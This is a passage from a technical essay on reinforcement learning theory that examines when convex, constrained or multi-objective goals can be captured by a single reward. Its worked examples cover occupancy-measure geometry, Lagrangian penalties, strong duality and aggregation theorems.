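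When f has several minimisers, an equivalent reward may not exist even if one of them is deterministic. Suppose the one-state agent must choose A at least 40% of the time, and f is the distance from d to the set of acceptable occupancy measures. Every x from 0.4 to 1 is then optimal. This set contains the corner x = 1, but it is not a face, because it includes 0.5, which is a mixture of 0 and 1, and excludes 0. A reward of 1 for A and 0 for B leads to acceptable behaviour, but makes x = 1 the only optimum. No reward leaves the agent free to choose B up to 60% of the time but no more.

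The same pattern appears in the main counterexample of Abel and colleagues, where the agent must take different actions in two alternating states. Let p and q be the probabilities of action 1 in the left and right states. The policy does not affect the state occupancies, so p and q are linear in d, and (p + q − 1)² is a convex objective. Its minimisers are the points with p + q = 1, which form a diagonal of the rectangle K, and a diagonal is not a face.

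### Which policies must tie

Suppose d* is in the relative interior of K and is optimal for some reward r. Then the segment from any other point d of K to d* can be extended slightly past d* without leaving K, to a point d* + ε(d* − d) with ε > 0. So d* is a mixture of d and this new point, and its return is a weighted average of theirs. Neither return can exceed that of d*, so all three are equal. Since d could be any point of K, all policies have the same return under r.

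A similar argument applies when d* is on the boundary. In that case, d* must tie with every point on the smallest face of K that contains it. A point d in K is on that face exactly when the segment from d to d* can be extended beyond d* without leaving K. *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses this test for occupancy measures in a more general class of environments.

The smallest face depends on which actions the optimal policy uses. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (Müller and Montúfar, 2021) shows that if every policy visits every state with positive probability, the faces of K match the faces of the set of policies. Each face of the set of policies is obtained by forbidding certain actions in certain states. With two states and two actions, for example, both shapes have four corners, four edges and one two-dimensional face.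 So if a reward makes a stochastic policy optimal, it also makes optimal every policy that takes only actions the stochastic policy sometimes takes in the same state. If a policy randomises between two actions in each of ten states, at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 deterministic policies must tie with it.

All policies can tie even when the reward is not constant, as in the two-room environment. Assign any number φ(s) to each state, and let

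r(s, a) = φ(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) φ(s′).

In the sum of discounted rewards, the term subtracted at each step cancels, on average, the φ added at the next. Only φ at the starting state remains, and the agent does not control that. The rewards of 0.87, 2.85 and 0.65 have this form, with φ = 8.7 for the left room and 6.5 for the right.

If every state is reachable, only rewards of this form make all policies tie. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that K lies in a space of dimension |S|(|A| − 1), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. When every state is reachable, K has that full dimension. Making all policies tie then imposes |S|(|A| − 1) independent conditions on the |S||A| numbers in a reward, which leaves |S| free numbers, one value of φ for each state.

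### Entropy and the choice of what to spread

Zahavy and colleagues need only one environment for their proof, but the face criterion gives a stronger result for the entropy of state-action occupancies. The function −u log u has infinite slope at u = 0, so if a policy never uses a state-action pair that another policy can reach, mixing in a little of the other policy raises the entropy. At the maximum, every reachable pair therefore has positive weight, which puts d* in the relative interior of K. Negative entropy is strictly convex, so d* is the only minimiser. This objective therefore has no equivalent reward in any environment where different policies can produce different occupancies.

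Zhang and colleagues instead define pure exploration by the entropy of the states alone. Under this definition, whether an equivalent reward exists depends on the environment and the discount factor. In the two-room environment with γ = 0.5, an agent that leaves the left room immediately spends half of the discounted time in each room, and under any other policy it spends more than half in the left room. Leaving immediately is therefore the only optimal policy, so a reward of 1 for being in the right room and 0 otherwise is equivalent. With γ = 0.9, an agent that leaves immediately spends 90% of the discounted time in the right room. The best policy has to delay leaving at random, and no equivalent reward exists. In the environment where the agent alternates between two states whatever it does, every policy has the same state entropy, so a constant reward is equivalent.

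Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a widely used method, adds to the reward a bonus for choosing actions unpredictably. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) classifies it as a convex problem because the bonus depends on the policy and is not linear in d. In the one-state example, suppose A earns 1 more than B and the bonus is the entropy of the action choice, with weight 1. The optimal agent then chooses A about 73% of the time. Without the bonus, no reward makes that policy the only optimal one.

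### Matching an expert

An imitation objective may or may not have an equivalent reward, depending on the expert. If the agent minimises the squared distance ‖d − d_E‖² and can reproduce the expert's occupancy measure d_E in the environment, then d_E is the only minimiser. An equivalent reward therefore exists exactly when d_E is a corner, which means that the expert acts deterministically in the states it visits. The table gives the results for the one-state example, where x is the probability of choosing A.

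| Objective | Optimal x | Rewards that make all of these x optimal | Equivalent rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest entropy | 0.5 | r_A = r_B | None |
| Closest to an expert that always chooses A | 1 | r_A ≥ r_B | r_A > r_B |
| Closest to an expert that chooses A 70% of the time | 0.7 | r_A = r_B | None |
| Choose A at least 40% of the time | 0.4 to 1 | r_A = r_B | None |

For the expert who always chooses A, the gradient formula sets r* to 0 for both actions, because the gradient of the squared distance, 2(d − d_E), is zero at d = d_E. This reward gives the agent no reason to prefer A, but a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B would.

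The formula can do better when the agent cannot copy the expert exactly. Suppose the agent in the two rooms, with γ = 0.9, tries to match an expert who started in the right room and stayed there, so d_E = (0, 0, 1). The agent has to start in the left room, and its closest match is to go right at once, which gives occupancies d* = (0, 0.1, 0.9). Then r* = 2(d_E − d*) = (0, −0.2, 0.2). Going at once earns 0.16 and always staying earns 0, so r* is equivalent to the objective.

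The same geometry makes it hard to infer a goal from behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for rewards under which an observed agent is optimal. If the agent spreads its time over all state-action pairs as evenly as it can, the only such rewards give every policy the same return, so they cannot explain why the agent chose this one. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) finds that the standard methods do not directly apply to agents that optimise concave utilities.

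That paper instead treats the agent's problem as a mean-field game, where a very large number of identical players each receive a reward that depends on what the whole population does. When the population's occupancy measure is d*, the rewards are −∇f(d*), and the first-order condition means that no player can gain by deviating. For entropy in the one-state example, a population that chose A 90% of the time would face rewards of −log 0.9 ≈ 0.11 for A and −log 0.1 ≈ 2.30 for B (again dropping the constant), so players would switch to B. At 50% the rewards are equal. A fixed reward can also make A and B equally rewarding, but it would not move the population back to 50% if it drifted away.

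### Maximising a convex function

Some diversity objectives require maximising a convex function of the occupancy measure. Some corner of K always achieves the maximum, so there is a reward whose optimal policies all maximise the objective.

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that learn several policies, called skills, before they have any reward. Training maximises the mutual information between the choice of skill and the states the agent visits, which equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of each skill's state distribution from the average distribution of all the skills. For a fixed average, this divergence is convex in the skill's distribution, so the most distant distributions are at corners of the polytope of achievable state distributions. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that every learned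 skill lies at such a corner and is therefore optimal for some reward. The skills need not cover all the corners, however. In one illustration with three states, the method finds only two distinct skills.

Each skill has its own reward, but no single reward may express the whole collection. If the one-state agent learns two skills that differ as much as possible in their actions, one always chooses A and the other always chooses B. The first is the only optimal policy if r_A > r_B, and the second is the only optimal policy if r_B > r_A. A reward that makes both optimal also makes every mixture of them optimal.

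A constraint can make randomisation necessary again. In an example by Milosevic and Scherf, an agent on a five-by-five grid learns a diverse pair of policies while staying statistically close to an initial policy. Such a constraint can exclude the corners of K, so the best remaining policies may be stochastic.

### Are ties harmless?

The intended policy is optimal for r*, but a learner may find another policy that ties with it. This does no harm when all the tied policies are acceptable. For example, an agent with two equally good routes to a goal can take either. In that case the minimisers of f form a face, and the reward is equivalent to f.

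When the tie includes unacceptable policies, something other than the reward has to determine which one the agent learns. Suppose one designer wants the one-state agent to choose A half the time, and another wants 70%. Both need r_A = r_B. If both use a reward of 0 and the same learning algorithm, their agents will learn in the same way, so at least one designer won't get the policy they want. An algorithm that starts from equal probabilities and leaves them unchanged when rewards are equal will satisfy the first designer, but only because its starting point matches the goal. An algorithm that breaks ties by taking the first action on its list will choose A every time, which gives the lowest possible entropy.

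Small errors in the reward also break ties. In the two-room environment, raising the reward for staying on the left from 0.87 to 0.88 makes always staying the only optimal policy, again with an entropy of zero. Errors of this size are routine because learning algorithms estimate returns from samples. Any error that does not affect all policies equally reduces the optimal set to a smaller face, which contains no point in the relative interior of K. An optimum at a corner can tolerate much larger errors. If A earns 1 and B earns 0, always choosing A remains the only optimum as long as each reward is off by less than 0.5.

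A designer could break the tie deliberately by adding a small entropy bonus. With a constant reward in the one-state example, a bonus of any positive size makes x = 0.5 the only optimum. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves more generally that strictly convex regularisation makes the whole objective strictly convex in the occupancy measure, so only one occupancy measure is optimal. But the agent is then maximising a reward plus a nonlinear function of d, and the nonlinear part selects the behaviour.

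## Constraints and the limits of a fixed penalty

A common way to keep an agent within a limit is to subtract a penalty from its reward. If a delivery robot uses too much battery, its designers can subtract a penalty for each unit it uses and raise the penalty until its average use falls below the limit. This leaves the robot with a single reward to maximise. A large enough penalty can exactly replace some limits, but no penalty can exactly replace most limits on an average, because any penalty that makes the intended behaviour optimal also makes some unintended behaviour optimal.

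### From a constraint to a penalty

With one constraint, a constrained MDP is the linear program

maximise ⟨r₀, d⟩ over d in K, subject to ⟨r₁, d⟩ ≥ c.

In a small environment, a standard solver finds the best d, and dividing by the state totals gives the policy. In a large one, nobody can list the entries of d, so it would help to turn the problem into ordinary reinforcement learning. The usual method moves the constraint into the objective with a weight λ ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier. The result is the Lagrangian:

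L(d, λ) = ⟨r₀, d⟩ + λ(⟨r₁, d⟩ − c) = ⟨r₀ + λr₁, d⟩ − λc.

Suppose the agent picks d to maximize L, and an adversary then picks λ to minimize it. If d violates the constraint, the bracket is negative, and the adversary can push L down without limit by raising λ. If d satisfies the constraint, the adversary's best choice is to make the second term zero, which leaves ⟨r₀, d⟩. The agent's best choice therefore solves the constrained problem.

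When λ is fixed at its optimal value, λ*, the term λ*c is the same for every policy, so the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r₀ + λ*r₁, where λ* is the exchange rate between the two rewards. Maximising this reward does not always solve the constrained problem. Every reward has a deterministic optimal policy, but in some constrained MDPs every deterministic policy is either suboptimal or in breach of the constraint. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* uses the term "the scalarization fallacy" for the belief that maximising the combined reward is enough.

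### One reward for every threshold

Szepesvári illustrates the fallacy with one state and two actions, A and B. Let x be the probability of choosing A. The reward r₀ is −1 for A and 0 for B, while r₁ is 1 for A and 0 for B. The goal is to maximise the expected value of r₀ while keeping the expected value of r₁ at least ½. This means minimising x subject to x ≥ ½, so the solution is x = ½.

The combined reward is λ − 1 for A and 0 for B. If λ is below 1, the agent always chooses B and violates the constraint. If λ is above 1, it always chooses A, twice as often as the constraint requires. At λ = 1 both actions earn 0, so every x from 0 to 1 is optimal.

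The quota has no effect on this reward. If the designer raised it from 0.5 to 0.9, λ* would still be 1 and both actions would still earn 0.

The same difficulty arises in any finite environment where a single constraint rules out all the policies that maximise r₀. The best remaining policies must then meet the threshold c exactly. If one of them had slack, mixing in a little of an unconstrained optimum would raise the return without breaking the constraint. A deterministic policy can therefore be optimal only if its r₁-return equals c. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so this can happen for only finitely many values of c. At every other threshold, every optimal policy is stochastic, and by the face criterion no reward is equivalent to the constrained problem, whether or not it has the form r₀ + λr₁.

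### An optimum that depends on the starting point

Szepesvári's other example uses the two-room environment, but the agent starts in the left room with probability β and in the right room otherwise. The discount factor is 0, so only the first step counts. Under r₀, staying in the left room earns 0, going earns 1, and being in the right room earns 1. r₁ is the same except that going earns −1. The agent must keep its expected r₁-return at or above 0.

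Let p be the probability of staying in the left room. The two returns are

- under r₀: β(1 − p) + (1 − β) = 1 − βp,
- under r₁: (1 − β) − β(1 − p).

Runs that start on the right earn a surplus under r₁, and each decision to go reduces it. The constraint holds if β(1 − p) ≤ 1 − β, which means p ≥ (2β − 1)/β. Since the r₀-return falls as p rises, the best p is the smallest allowed. For β = 0.8, the best p is 0.75, and the agent earns 0.4. The only deterministic policy that meets the constraint is to always stay, which earns 0.2.

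The best p changes with β. It is 1/3 when β = 0.6, and 0 when β is 0.5 or less. An ordinary MDP has a policy that is optimal from every starting state, because the agent's choices in one run don't affect what is best in another. A constraint on an average connects the runs, so how often an agent in the left room should go depends on how often other runs begin in the right room.

The Lagrangian reward does not reflect this dependence. It is 1 − λ for going and 0 for staying, so the two actions have equal reward at λ = 1. As β varies between 0.5 and 1, λ* stays at 1 and the reward does not change, but the best p takes every value between 0 and 1.

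The example also shows how much return can be lost by banning randomisation. When β = 0.51, the best policy stays about 4% of the time and earns 0.98. Always staying is still the only deterministic option, and it earns 0.49, the lowest return of any policy.

### How much randomness a constraint requires

The optimal policy seldom has to randomise in many states. Szepesvári quotes a result from a book by Eitan Altman that, with n constraints, some optimal policy randomises in at most n states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves a version for infinitely many states, in which an optimal policy needs at most n more actions than a deterministic one.

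For finite environments, the result follows from counting equations. If a linear program has an optimum over a polytope, it has one at a corner, and a corner has no more positive entries than the program has equations. There is one flow equation for each state and one equation for each of the n constraints. Every state the agent visits needs at least one action with positive weight, which leaves at most n extra actions across all states.

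With one constraint, the optimum can therefore lie on an edge of K, between two deterministic policies that act differently in a single state. One of them violates the constraint and the other strictly satisfies it. Even in the best case, all the policies on that edge tie under the reward r₀ + λ*r₁. This reward determines what to do in every other state, but not how often to take each action in the state where the two policies differ.

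Some designers would rather not randomise. Szepesvári mentions websites that would show customers different things at random, and self-driving cars, whose engineers must be able to explain each decision. But requiring a deterministic policy makes the problem much harder. Eugene Feinberg proved in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* that finding the best deterministic policy under constraints is NP-hard. Even checking whether a deterministic policy exists that satisfies the constraints is NP-hard.

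The proof turns the Hamiltonian cycle problem into a constrained MDP. The problem is to decide whether N points joined by one-way links allow a round trip that visits every point exactly once.

1. Make each point a state and each outgoing link an action.
2. Give a reward of 1 whenever the agent leaves the starting point, and 0 otherwise.
3. Use two constraints, one from below and one from above, to require a return of exactly 1/(1 − γᴺ).

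A deterministic agent that returns to the start every m steps earns 1/(1 − γᵐ), and one that never returns earns 1. To meet the constraints, the agent must return every N steps. It cannot repeat a point on the way, since it would then loop forever without reaching the start, so it must visit all N points. A deterministic policy therefore satisfies the constraints exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

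A stochastic policy can earn the required return even if no complete round trip exists. With four points and γ = ½, the required return is 16/15. If the graph contains a two-step loop through the start, with return 4/3, and a route that never revisits the start, with return 1, then a policy whose occupancy measure is one-fifth the loop's and four-fifths the route's earns exactly 16/15. Linear programming finds such policies in polynomial time.

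### Equal values, different policies

A well-known theorem from *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) may seem to contradict Szepesvári's argument. For each fixed λ, the highest value of the Lagrangian is at least the best constrained return, because the Lagrangian's second term is non-negative for every policy that meets the constraint. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimizes this upper bound. Paternain and colleagues prove that the minimum equals the best constrained return, provided that the rewards are bounded and some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare. This equality is called strong duality, or a zero duality gap.

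The proof relies on the convexity of the set of occupancy measures. Let V(c) be the best r₀-return when the threshold is c. If d₁ is optimal for the threshold c₁ and d₂ for c₂, then their average meets the average threshold and earns the average return. So V is a concave function, and some straight line touches its graph at c and lies on or above it everywhere else. Call the slope of this line −λ*. For any d in K,

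⟨r₀, d⟩ ≤ V(⟨r₁, d⟩) ≤ V(c) − λ*(⟨r₁, d⟩ − c).

The first inequality holds because d meets a threshold equal to its own r₁-return, and the second because the line lies above the graph. Rearranging gives L(d, λ*) ≤ V(c) for every d, so the bound at λ* equals V(c). The multiplier is thus the rate at which the agent loses r₀-return as the threshold rises.

For finite environments, this is ordinary linear programming duality. Paternain and colleagues extend it to continuous states and actions, and to policies that a neural network represents only approximately. If the network's action probabilities differ from the target policy's by at most ε in every state, the occupancy measures differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). This bound loosens quickly as γ approaches 1. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it is 1, which is half the largest difference possible between two distributions on this measure.

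Paternain and colleagues conclude that the constrained problem and its dual are equivalent. The two have the same optimal value, but solving the dual may not give the designer a policy that satisfies the constraint. When the task is to minimise x subject to x ≥ ½, the Lagrangian at λ* = 1 is −x + (x − ½), which equals −½ for every x. The best constrained return is also −½, so the duality gap is zero. Yet x = 0, which violates the constraint, achieves the same Lagrangian value as x = ½, because its higher return exactly offsets the penalty for the violation.

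Two years later, the same four researchers drew this distinction in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021). They prove that every policy that solves the constrained problem also maximises the Lagrangian at λ*, but that other policies may maximise it too. In their example, an agent moves between a base and two regions it has to monitor. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can return to the base or stay. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region, and its objective is to maximise its time at the base. The agent achieves the optimum by choosing between its two available moves with equal probability in every location, which gives each location a third of the time.

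The agent earns a reward of 1 for each time step at the base and a region's weight for each step in that region. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the base whenever it can and spends only half its time monitoring. If either weight is above 1, it goes to a region with the highest weight and stays there. The intended policy is optimal only when both weights are 1, but then every policy is optimal. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that finding the right policy among these ties is as hard as solving the original problem. They don't consider the example contrived, and they expect such ties to be widespread because constrained problems often need randomisation.

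Szepesvári compares the situation to rock, paper, scissors. If Alice knows that Bob will choose each option a third of the time, every strategy, including always playing rock, gives her the same expected winnings. But only the even mixture protects her if Bob can adapt. A fixed penalty is like an opponent who never adapts. The solution to the constrained problem is the policy that still does well when λ can change in response to it, which is why some algorithms keep adjusting λ during training.

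Strong duality can fail when the designer does not know the transition probabilities and wants guarantees for the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability can lie anywhere in a range. The duality gap is positive but becomes zero when the range shrinks to a single value. The worst-case probabilities can differ between policies, so returns are no longer linear functions on one fixed polytope, and the averaging step in the proof of strong duality fails.

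### When one reward is enough

In the simplest favourable case, every policy that maximises r₀ already satisfies the constraint, so r₀ alone is an equivalent reward. This happens in the two-room example when β is below 0.5, because going at once is then both best and permitted. Every maximiser must satisfy the constraint because the agent might learn any of them.

A constraint that changes the optimum can still have an equivalent reward if the optimal set is a face of K. Suppose a robot has three settings. Each hour, driving fast makes 3 deliveries and uses 2 units of battery, driving at medium speed makes 2 and uses 1, and parking does neither. If average use must not exceed 1 unit an hour, the best policy is always to drive at medium speed. Alternating equally between fast and parked would use the same amount of battery but make only 1.5 deliveries an hour. With a penalty of λ per unit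 of battery, the hourly rewards for the three settings are 3 − 2λ, 2 − λ and 0. Any λ strictly between 1 and 2 makes medium speed the only optimum, so the designer need not find an exact value.

This works only because the limit equals the battery use of a deterministic policy. If the limit is 0.9, the robot should drive at medium speed 90% of the time and park for the rest. With a penalty just below 2, it drives all the time and exceeds the limit, and with one just above 2, it stays parked.

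A rule that forbids a state-action pair has an equivalent reward whenever the agent can avoid the pair. The rule requires d(s, a) = 0, which defines a face F of K. The policies in F with the highest r₀-return form a face of F, and since F is a face of K, they also form a face of K.

A finite penalty is enough to enforce the ban. Let V_F be the best return in F, and let C be the penalty for the forbidden pair. A corner v outside F earns ⟨r₀, v⟩ − C · v(s, a), which is less than V_F if

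C > (⟨r₀, v⟩ − V_F) / v(s, a).

K has finitely many corners, so some finite C exceeds all these ratios. At that penalty, every optimal policy obeys the ban and is the best of those that do. Any larger penalty gives the same optimal policies, because a policy in F never incurs it.

### Bans and budgets

In the two-room environment, a penalty works differently for a ban than for a budget. Suppose the agent starts in the left room with γ = 0.9, and only the right room gives a reward, of 1 per step. If the agent goes at once, its occupancies are 0.1 for the pair (left, go) and 0.9 for the right room, so with a penalty C for going, it earns 0.9 − 0.1C. If it always stays, it earns 0.

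If the designer wants to forbid going, any penalty above 9 works. If the designer instead limits the occupancy of going to 0.05, the best policy stays with probability 0.91 at each step. But a penalty below 9 makes the agent go at once, a penalty above 9 makes it stay forever, and a penalty of exactly 9 makes all policies equally good.

A ban is a budget with a limit of zero. A quantity that is never negative can average zero only if it is zero in every run (apart from runs of probability zero), so a ban stated as a limit on an average still applies to each run separately. With a positive budget, however, the agent can exceed the limit in some runs as long as it stays far enough below it in others.

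*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) develops this contrast for systems with deterministic transitions and a set of failure states. Some states are not failures but lead inevitably to one, as when a robot has already driven off a shelf. The ban therefore requires the agent to stay among the states from which it can avoid failure forever. Within that set, the problem is an ordinary MDP, so unlike the budget problem in Szepesvári's example, it has a deterministic optimal policy that does not depend on the starting distribution.

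Massiani and colleagues prove that there is a finite penalty above which all optimal policies are safe and also optimal for the constrained problem. They assume that once failure is inevitable, it happens within some fixed time. They also give a counterexample for constraints that allow some risk, in which the discount factor is 0.1 and the discounted risk can be at most 0.01. The agent should take the risky action with probability 0.1, but a penalty of 10 makes every probability from 0 to 1 optimal. They conclude that penalties alone are a poor tool for tasks that permit some risk.

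The size of a sufficient penalty depends on how soon failure follows the mistake. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) analyses agents that receive −C at every step after they enter an unsafe state. Let the other rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and suppose that an unsafe action leads to an unsafe state within H steps. At best, the unsafe action earns r_max for H steps and −C from then on. A safe action earns at least r_min forever. Comparing the discounted sums shows that the safe action is better whenever

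C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, a penalty of 1.9 is enough if failure comes within 10 steps, but a delay of 50 steps requires about 193. Massiani and colleagues also find that the required penalty grows exponentially with the delay. They recommend penalising the earliest sign that failure has become unavoidable, so that discounting shrinks the penalty less.

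The penalty needed also depends on the task reward. In a simulated satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, Massiani and colleagues found that any positive penalty was enough when the only other reward was for reaching the target orbit. When they instead rewarded the satellite for being near the right altitude at any speed, the penalty had to be about 111 times that reward. The satellite also received this second reward on trajectories that ended in failure.

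Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (*ROSARL*, 2023) use such results to defend the reward hypothesis. They argue that designers should improve the reward instead of adding a separate cost, which can be just as hard to specify. They study tasks that end in either a safe or an unsafe state, possibly with random transitions, and look for a penalty that makes the agent minimise its probability of ending in an unsafe one. Their formula multiplies the range of the rewards by the longest expected time to finish the task, then divides by a measure of how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. If the rewards range over 1 unit, the longest expected time is 10 steps and the measure is 0.5, the penalty is 20. Since designers rarely know these quantities, the agent estimates the penalty from the highest and lowest values it has learned so far.

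Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without touching any hazards. The robot learned to complete the task safely, while algorithms with explicit constraints often violated them. The comparison set the allowed cost to zero, which amounts to a ban, so the result agrees with the theory but is not evidence about budgets. When the agent cannot rule out failure, minimising the probability of failure is a different goal from keeping it below 1%. A designer who would accept slightly more risk for much better performance still needs a budget.

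### Tuning penalties in practice

Designers use fixed penalties for budgets, often successfully. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark in which penalty methods satisfied the constraints and outperformed specialised constrained algorithms. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against fixed penalties for strict requirements in deep learning, but acknowledge that moderate tuning often gives acceptable results. They also consider a penalty more natural when the designer has a preference but no definite threshold.

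The geometry helps to explain these successes. Missing a threshold slightly is often harmless, and in a large environment some deterministic policy may come very close to it. Suppose the robot visits 1,000 streets equally often and decides on each whether to drive or wait. If deliveries per unit of battery vary from street to street, raising the penalty on battery use makes the robot stop driving on the streets one by one, starting with the least productive, so its battery use falls in small steps. But if every street is equally productive, the robot stops driving on all of them at the same penalty, as in the one-state examples.

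Tuning penalty weights takes more work as the number of constraints grows. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) trained agents for a video-game task. The character had to reach a goal while meeting three requirements: looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off forbidden terrain 99% of the time, and having energy left 99% of the time. For each requirement, the researchers tried seven penalty weights, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained a separate agent for every combination.

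| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met the requirements and did well at the task |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many |
| Marker and terrain | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, terrain and energy | 343 | 0 |

Looking at the marker was easy because it hardly interfered with reaching the goal, whereas the forbidden terrain was often in the way. All 343 runs failed, but a finer grid or an expert's guess might have found weights that work. The experiment also doesn't show whether the rewards had the wrong optimum or training failed to find the right one. That difference may not matter much to a designer who has to pay for the runs.

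Finding a fixed penalty that satisfies even one constraint can take several training runs. Ramirez and colleagues describe a neural network in which at least half of the parameters had to be zero. It took seven full training runs to find a suitable penalty, two to bracket the target and five to narrow the range. They also trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalties spread over six orders of magnitude, and none brought the average within a percentage point of the target. Smaller penalties gave averages of 54% or less, and larger ones gave 75% or more. A method that adjusted the weight on the constraint during training met the target for 15 of 20 step sizes, with an accuracy of 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed penalty that came closest to the target. They note that a finer search might have found a good fixed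 penalty.

Those two experiments are not reinforcement learning, and they involve a further difficulty. In a nonconvex problem, there may be no penalty weight for which the constrained optimum is optimal, even tied with other solutions. Strong duality rules this out for occupancy measures, but not for the parameters of a neural network with limited capacity.

A penalty that works may also stop working when circumstances change. In the robot example, a penalty weight of 1.5 keeps battery use at the limit of 1. If the limit drops to 0.9, medium speed is still optimal under that weight, so the robot exceeds the new limit. If cold weather raises the battery use of every driving setting by 20%, the robot still drives at medium speed, which now uses 1.2 units. A designer who had written the limit into the problem would change one number in the first case and none in the second, though the agent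 would need retraining in both. With a penalty, the designer has to search for a new weight each time, and in both cases no weight makes the best policy the only optimum.

Ramirez and colleagues also object that penalties weaken accountability. Outsiders can check a stated limit, and anyone who relaxes it has to change it openly. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement just as effectively, but can pass for routine tuning.

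## Weighted sums and the axioms behind a single reward

A penalty can make the intended policy the only optimum and still rank the other policies wrongly. For the delivery robot limited to 1 unit of battery an hour, a suitable penalty makes medium speed the only optimum. Among the other policies, a designer who takes the limit seriously would rank parking above driving fast, which breaks the limit, and would rank alternating equally between the two above parking, because it makes some deliveries within the limit. No reward can produce this order, because alternating always earns the average of what driving fast and parking earn, so if driving fast earns less than parking, alternating does too.

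Skalse and Abate worked out which goals built from several rewards have a single reward that ranks all policies the same way the goal does. Other work, based on decision theory, starts from a designer's preferences and finds the conditions under which some reward captures them.

### Why only weighted sums work

Let r₁, …, r_k be reward functions with a common discount factor, and suppose an objective ranks policies using only their k expected returns. Skalse and Abate prove that if a single reward gives the same ranking, then so does some weighted sum w₁r₁ + … + w_k r_k. The weights can be zero or negative.

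The proof uses the fact that returns are linear in the occupancy measure d.

1. Suppose that a reward r gives the same ranking as the objective. If two policies agree on all k returns, the objective ties them, so r must tie them as well.
2. Start from a point d in the relative interior of the polytope K, and take any direction v within K along which none of the k returns changes. For a small enough ε, the point d + εv is still in K and agrees with d on all k returns. By step 1, the return under r does not change along v either.
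3. A linear function that is zero wherever k other linear functions are all zero is a weighted sum of those k functions. The difference between two policies' returns under r is therefore a weighted sum of the differences in their k returns, with the same weights for every pair of policies.

Therefore, if no set of penalty weights gives the right ranking, the designer has no reason to look for a different reward on the same states and actions.

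The theorem concerns how an objective ranks policies, not its formula. For example, if no policy can make more than 3 deliveries an hour, minimising the squared shortfall from 10 is a convex, nonlinear objective that ranks policies exactly as the number of deliveries does. The theorem also applies to convex objectives in general, because each entry d(s, a) is itself an expected return (up to the constant 1 − γ) for a reward of 1 on that state-action pair and 0 elsewhere. An objective f(d) therefore has a reward with the same ranking only if f is a strictly monotonic function of some linear function of d.

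A similar theorem is well known in social choice theory, which studies how to combine the preferences of individuals into those of a group. The economist John Harsanyi proved it in 1955 for a group that ranks lotteries by expected utility, as each of its members does. If the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are, its utility is a weighted sum of theirs. The members correspond to the rewards in Skalse and Abate's theorem, and the outcomes of the lotteries to the possible runs of the agent.

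Harsanyi's theorem assumes finitely many outcomes and considers every lottery over them. An agent can have infinitely many possible runs, and it can produce only the distributions over runs that some policy generates. Skalse and Abate note that Harsanyi's result does not hold in general under these conditions. It still holds for expected returns because a policy affects them only through d, which has finitely many entries.

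### Four rankings that are not weighted sums

Skalse and Abate apply the theorem to four common ways of combining rewards. For each one, a single reward gives the same ranking only in degenerate cases.

**Lexicographic ranking** compares policies on the first return and uses the second only to break ties, as a hospital robot might put safety before speed. A weighted sum generally can't reproduce this ranking. If it puts any weight on speed, a large enough gain in speed outweighs a small enough loss of safety, and if it puts none, ties in safety stay unbroken. A very large weight on safety would work if only deterministic policies were allowed, because there are finitely many of them and so a smallest nonzero difference in safety. Stochastic policies can differ in safety by arbitrarily small amounts, so no weight is large enough. The exception is when every reward, apart from those under which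 all policies tie, ranks policies in the same order as the first or in exactly the opposite order. The lower-priority rewards then have no ties to break.

**Max-min ranking** judges a policy by its lowest return. In the one-state example, suppose action A earns 1 under the first reward only and B earns 1 under the second only. Always choosing A and always choosing B both have a lowest return of 0, while mixing them equally gives 0.5. Under any single reward, a mixture of two tied policies ties with them, so no single reward can express this ranking. Skalse and Abate make an exception when one return is never higher than the others, since only that reward then matters. They overlook another exception, in which the rewards agree on the order of all policies. If the two returns are x and 2x − 0.5, for x between 0 and 1, each is the lower one for some policies, but the lower of the two always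 rises with x, so either reward alone gives the same ranking.

**Threshold counting** ranks policies by how many of the k returns reach their thresholds, so its ranking has at most k + 1 levels. If a reward gives two policies different returns, its ranking has infinitely many levels, because mixtures of the two policies earn every return in between. The count can therefore match a reward only if it is the same for all policies, which happens when, for each threshold, either every policy meets it or none does.

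**Constrained ranking** places policies that meet a threshold above those that miss it. It orders the policies that meet the threshold by their main return, and the policies that miss it by how close they come. One reward is enough if no policy reaches the threshold, if every policy does, or if the two rewards rank policies identically. None of these conditions holds in the robot example.

### Five axioms

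Skalse and Abate's theorem takes several rewards as given. Bowling and colleagues instead start from a preference over probability distributions on finite histories and give five axioms under which a reward represents it. In the axioms, A, B and C are such distributions, and the mixture pA + (1 − p)C means drawing a history from A with probability p and from C otherwise.

- **Completeness.** For any A and B, the designer prefers one of them or is indifferent.
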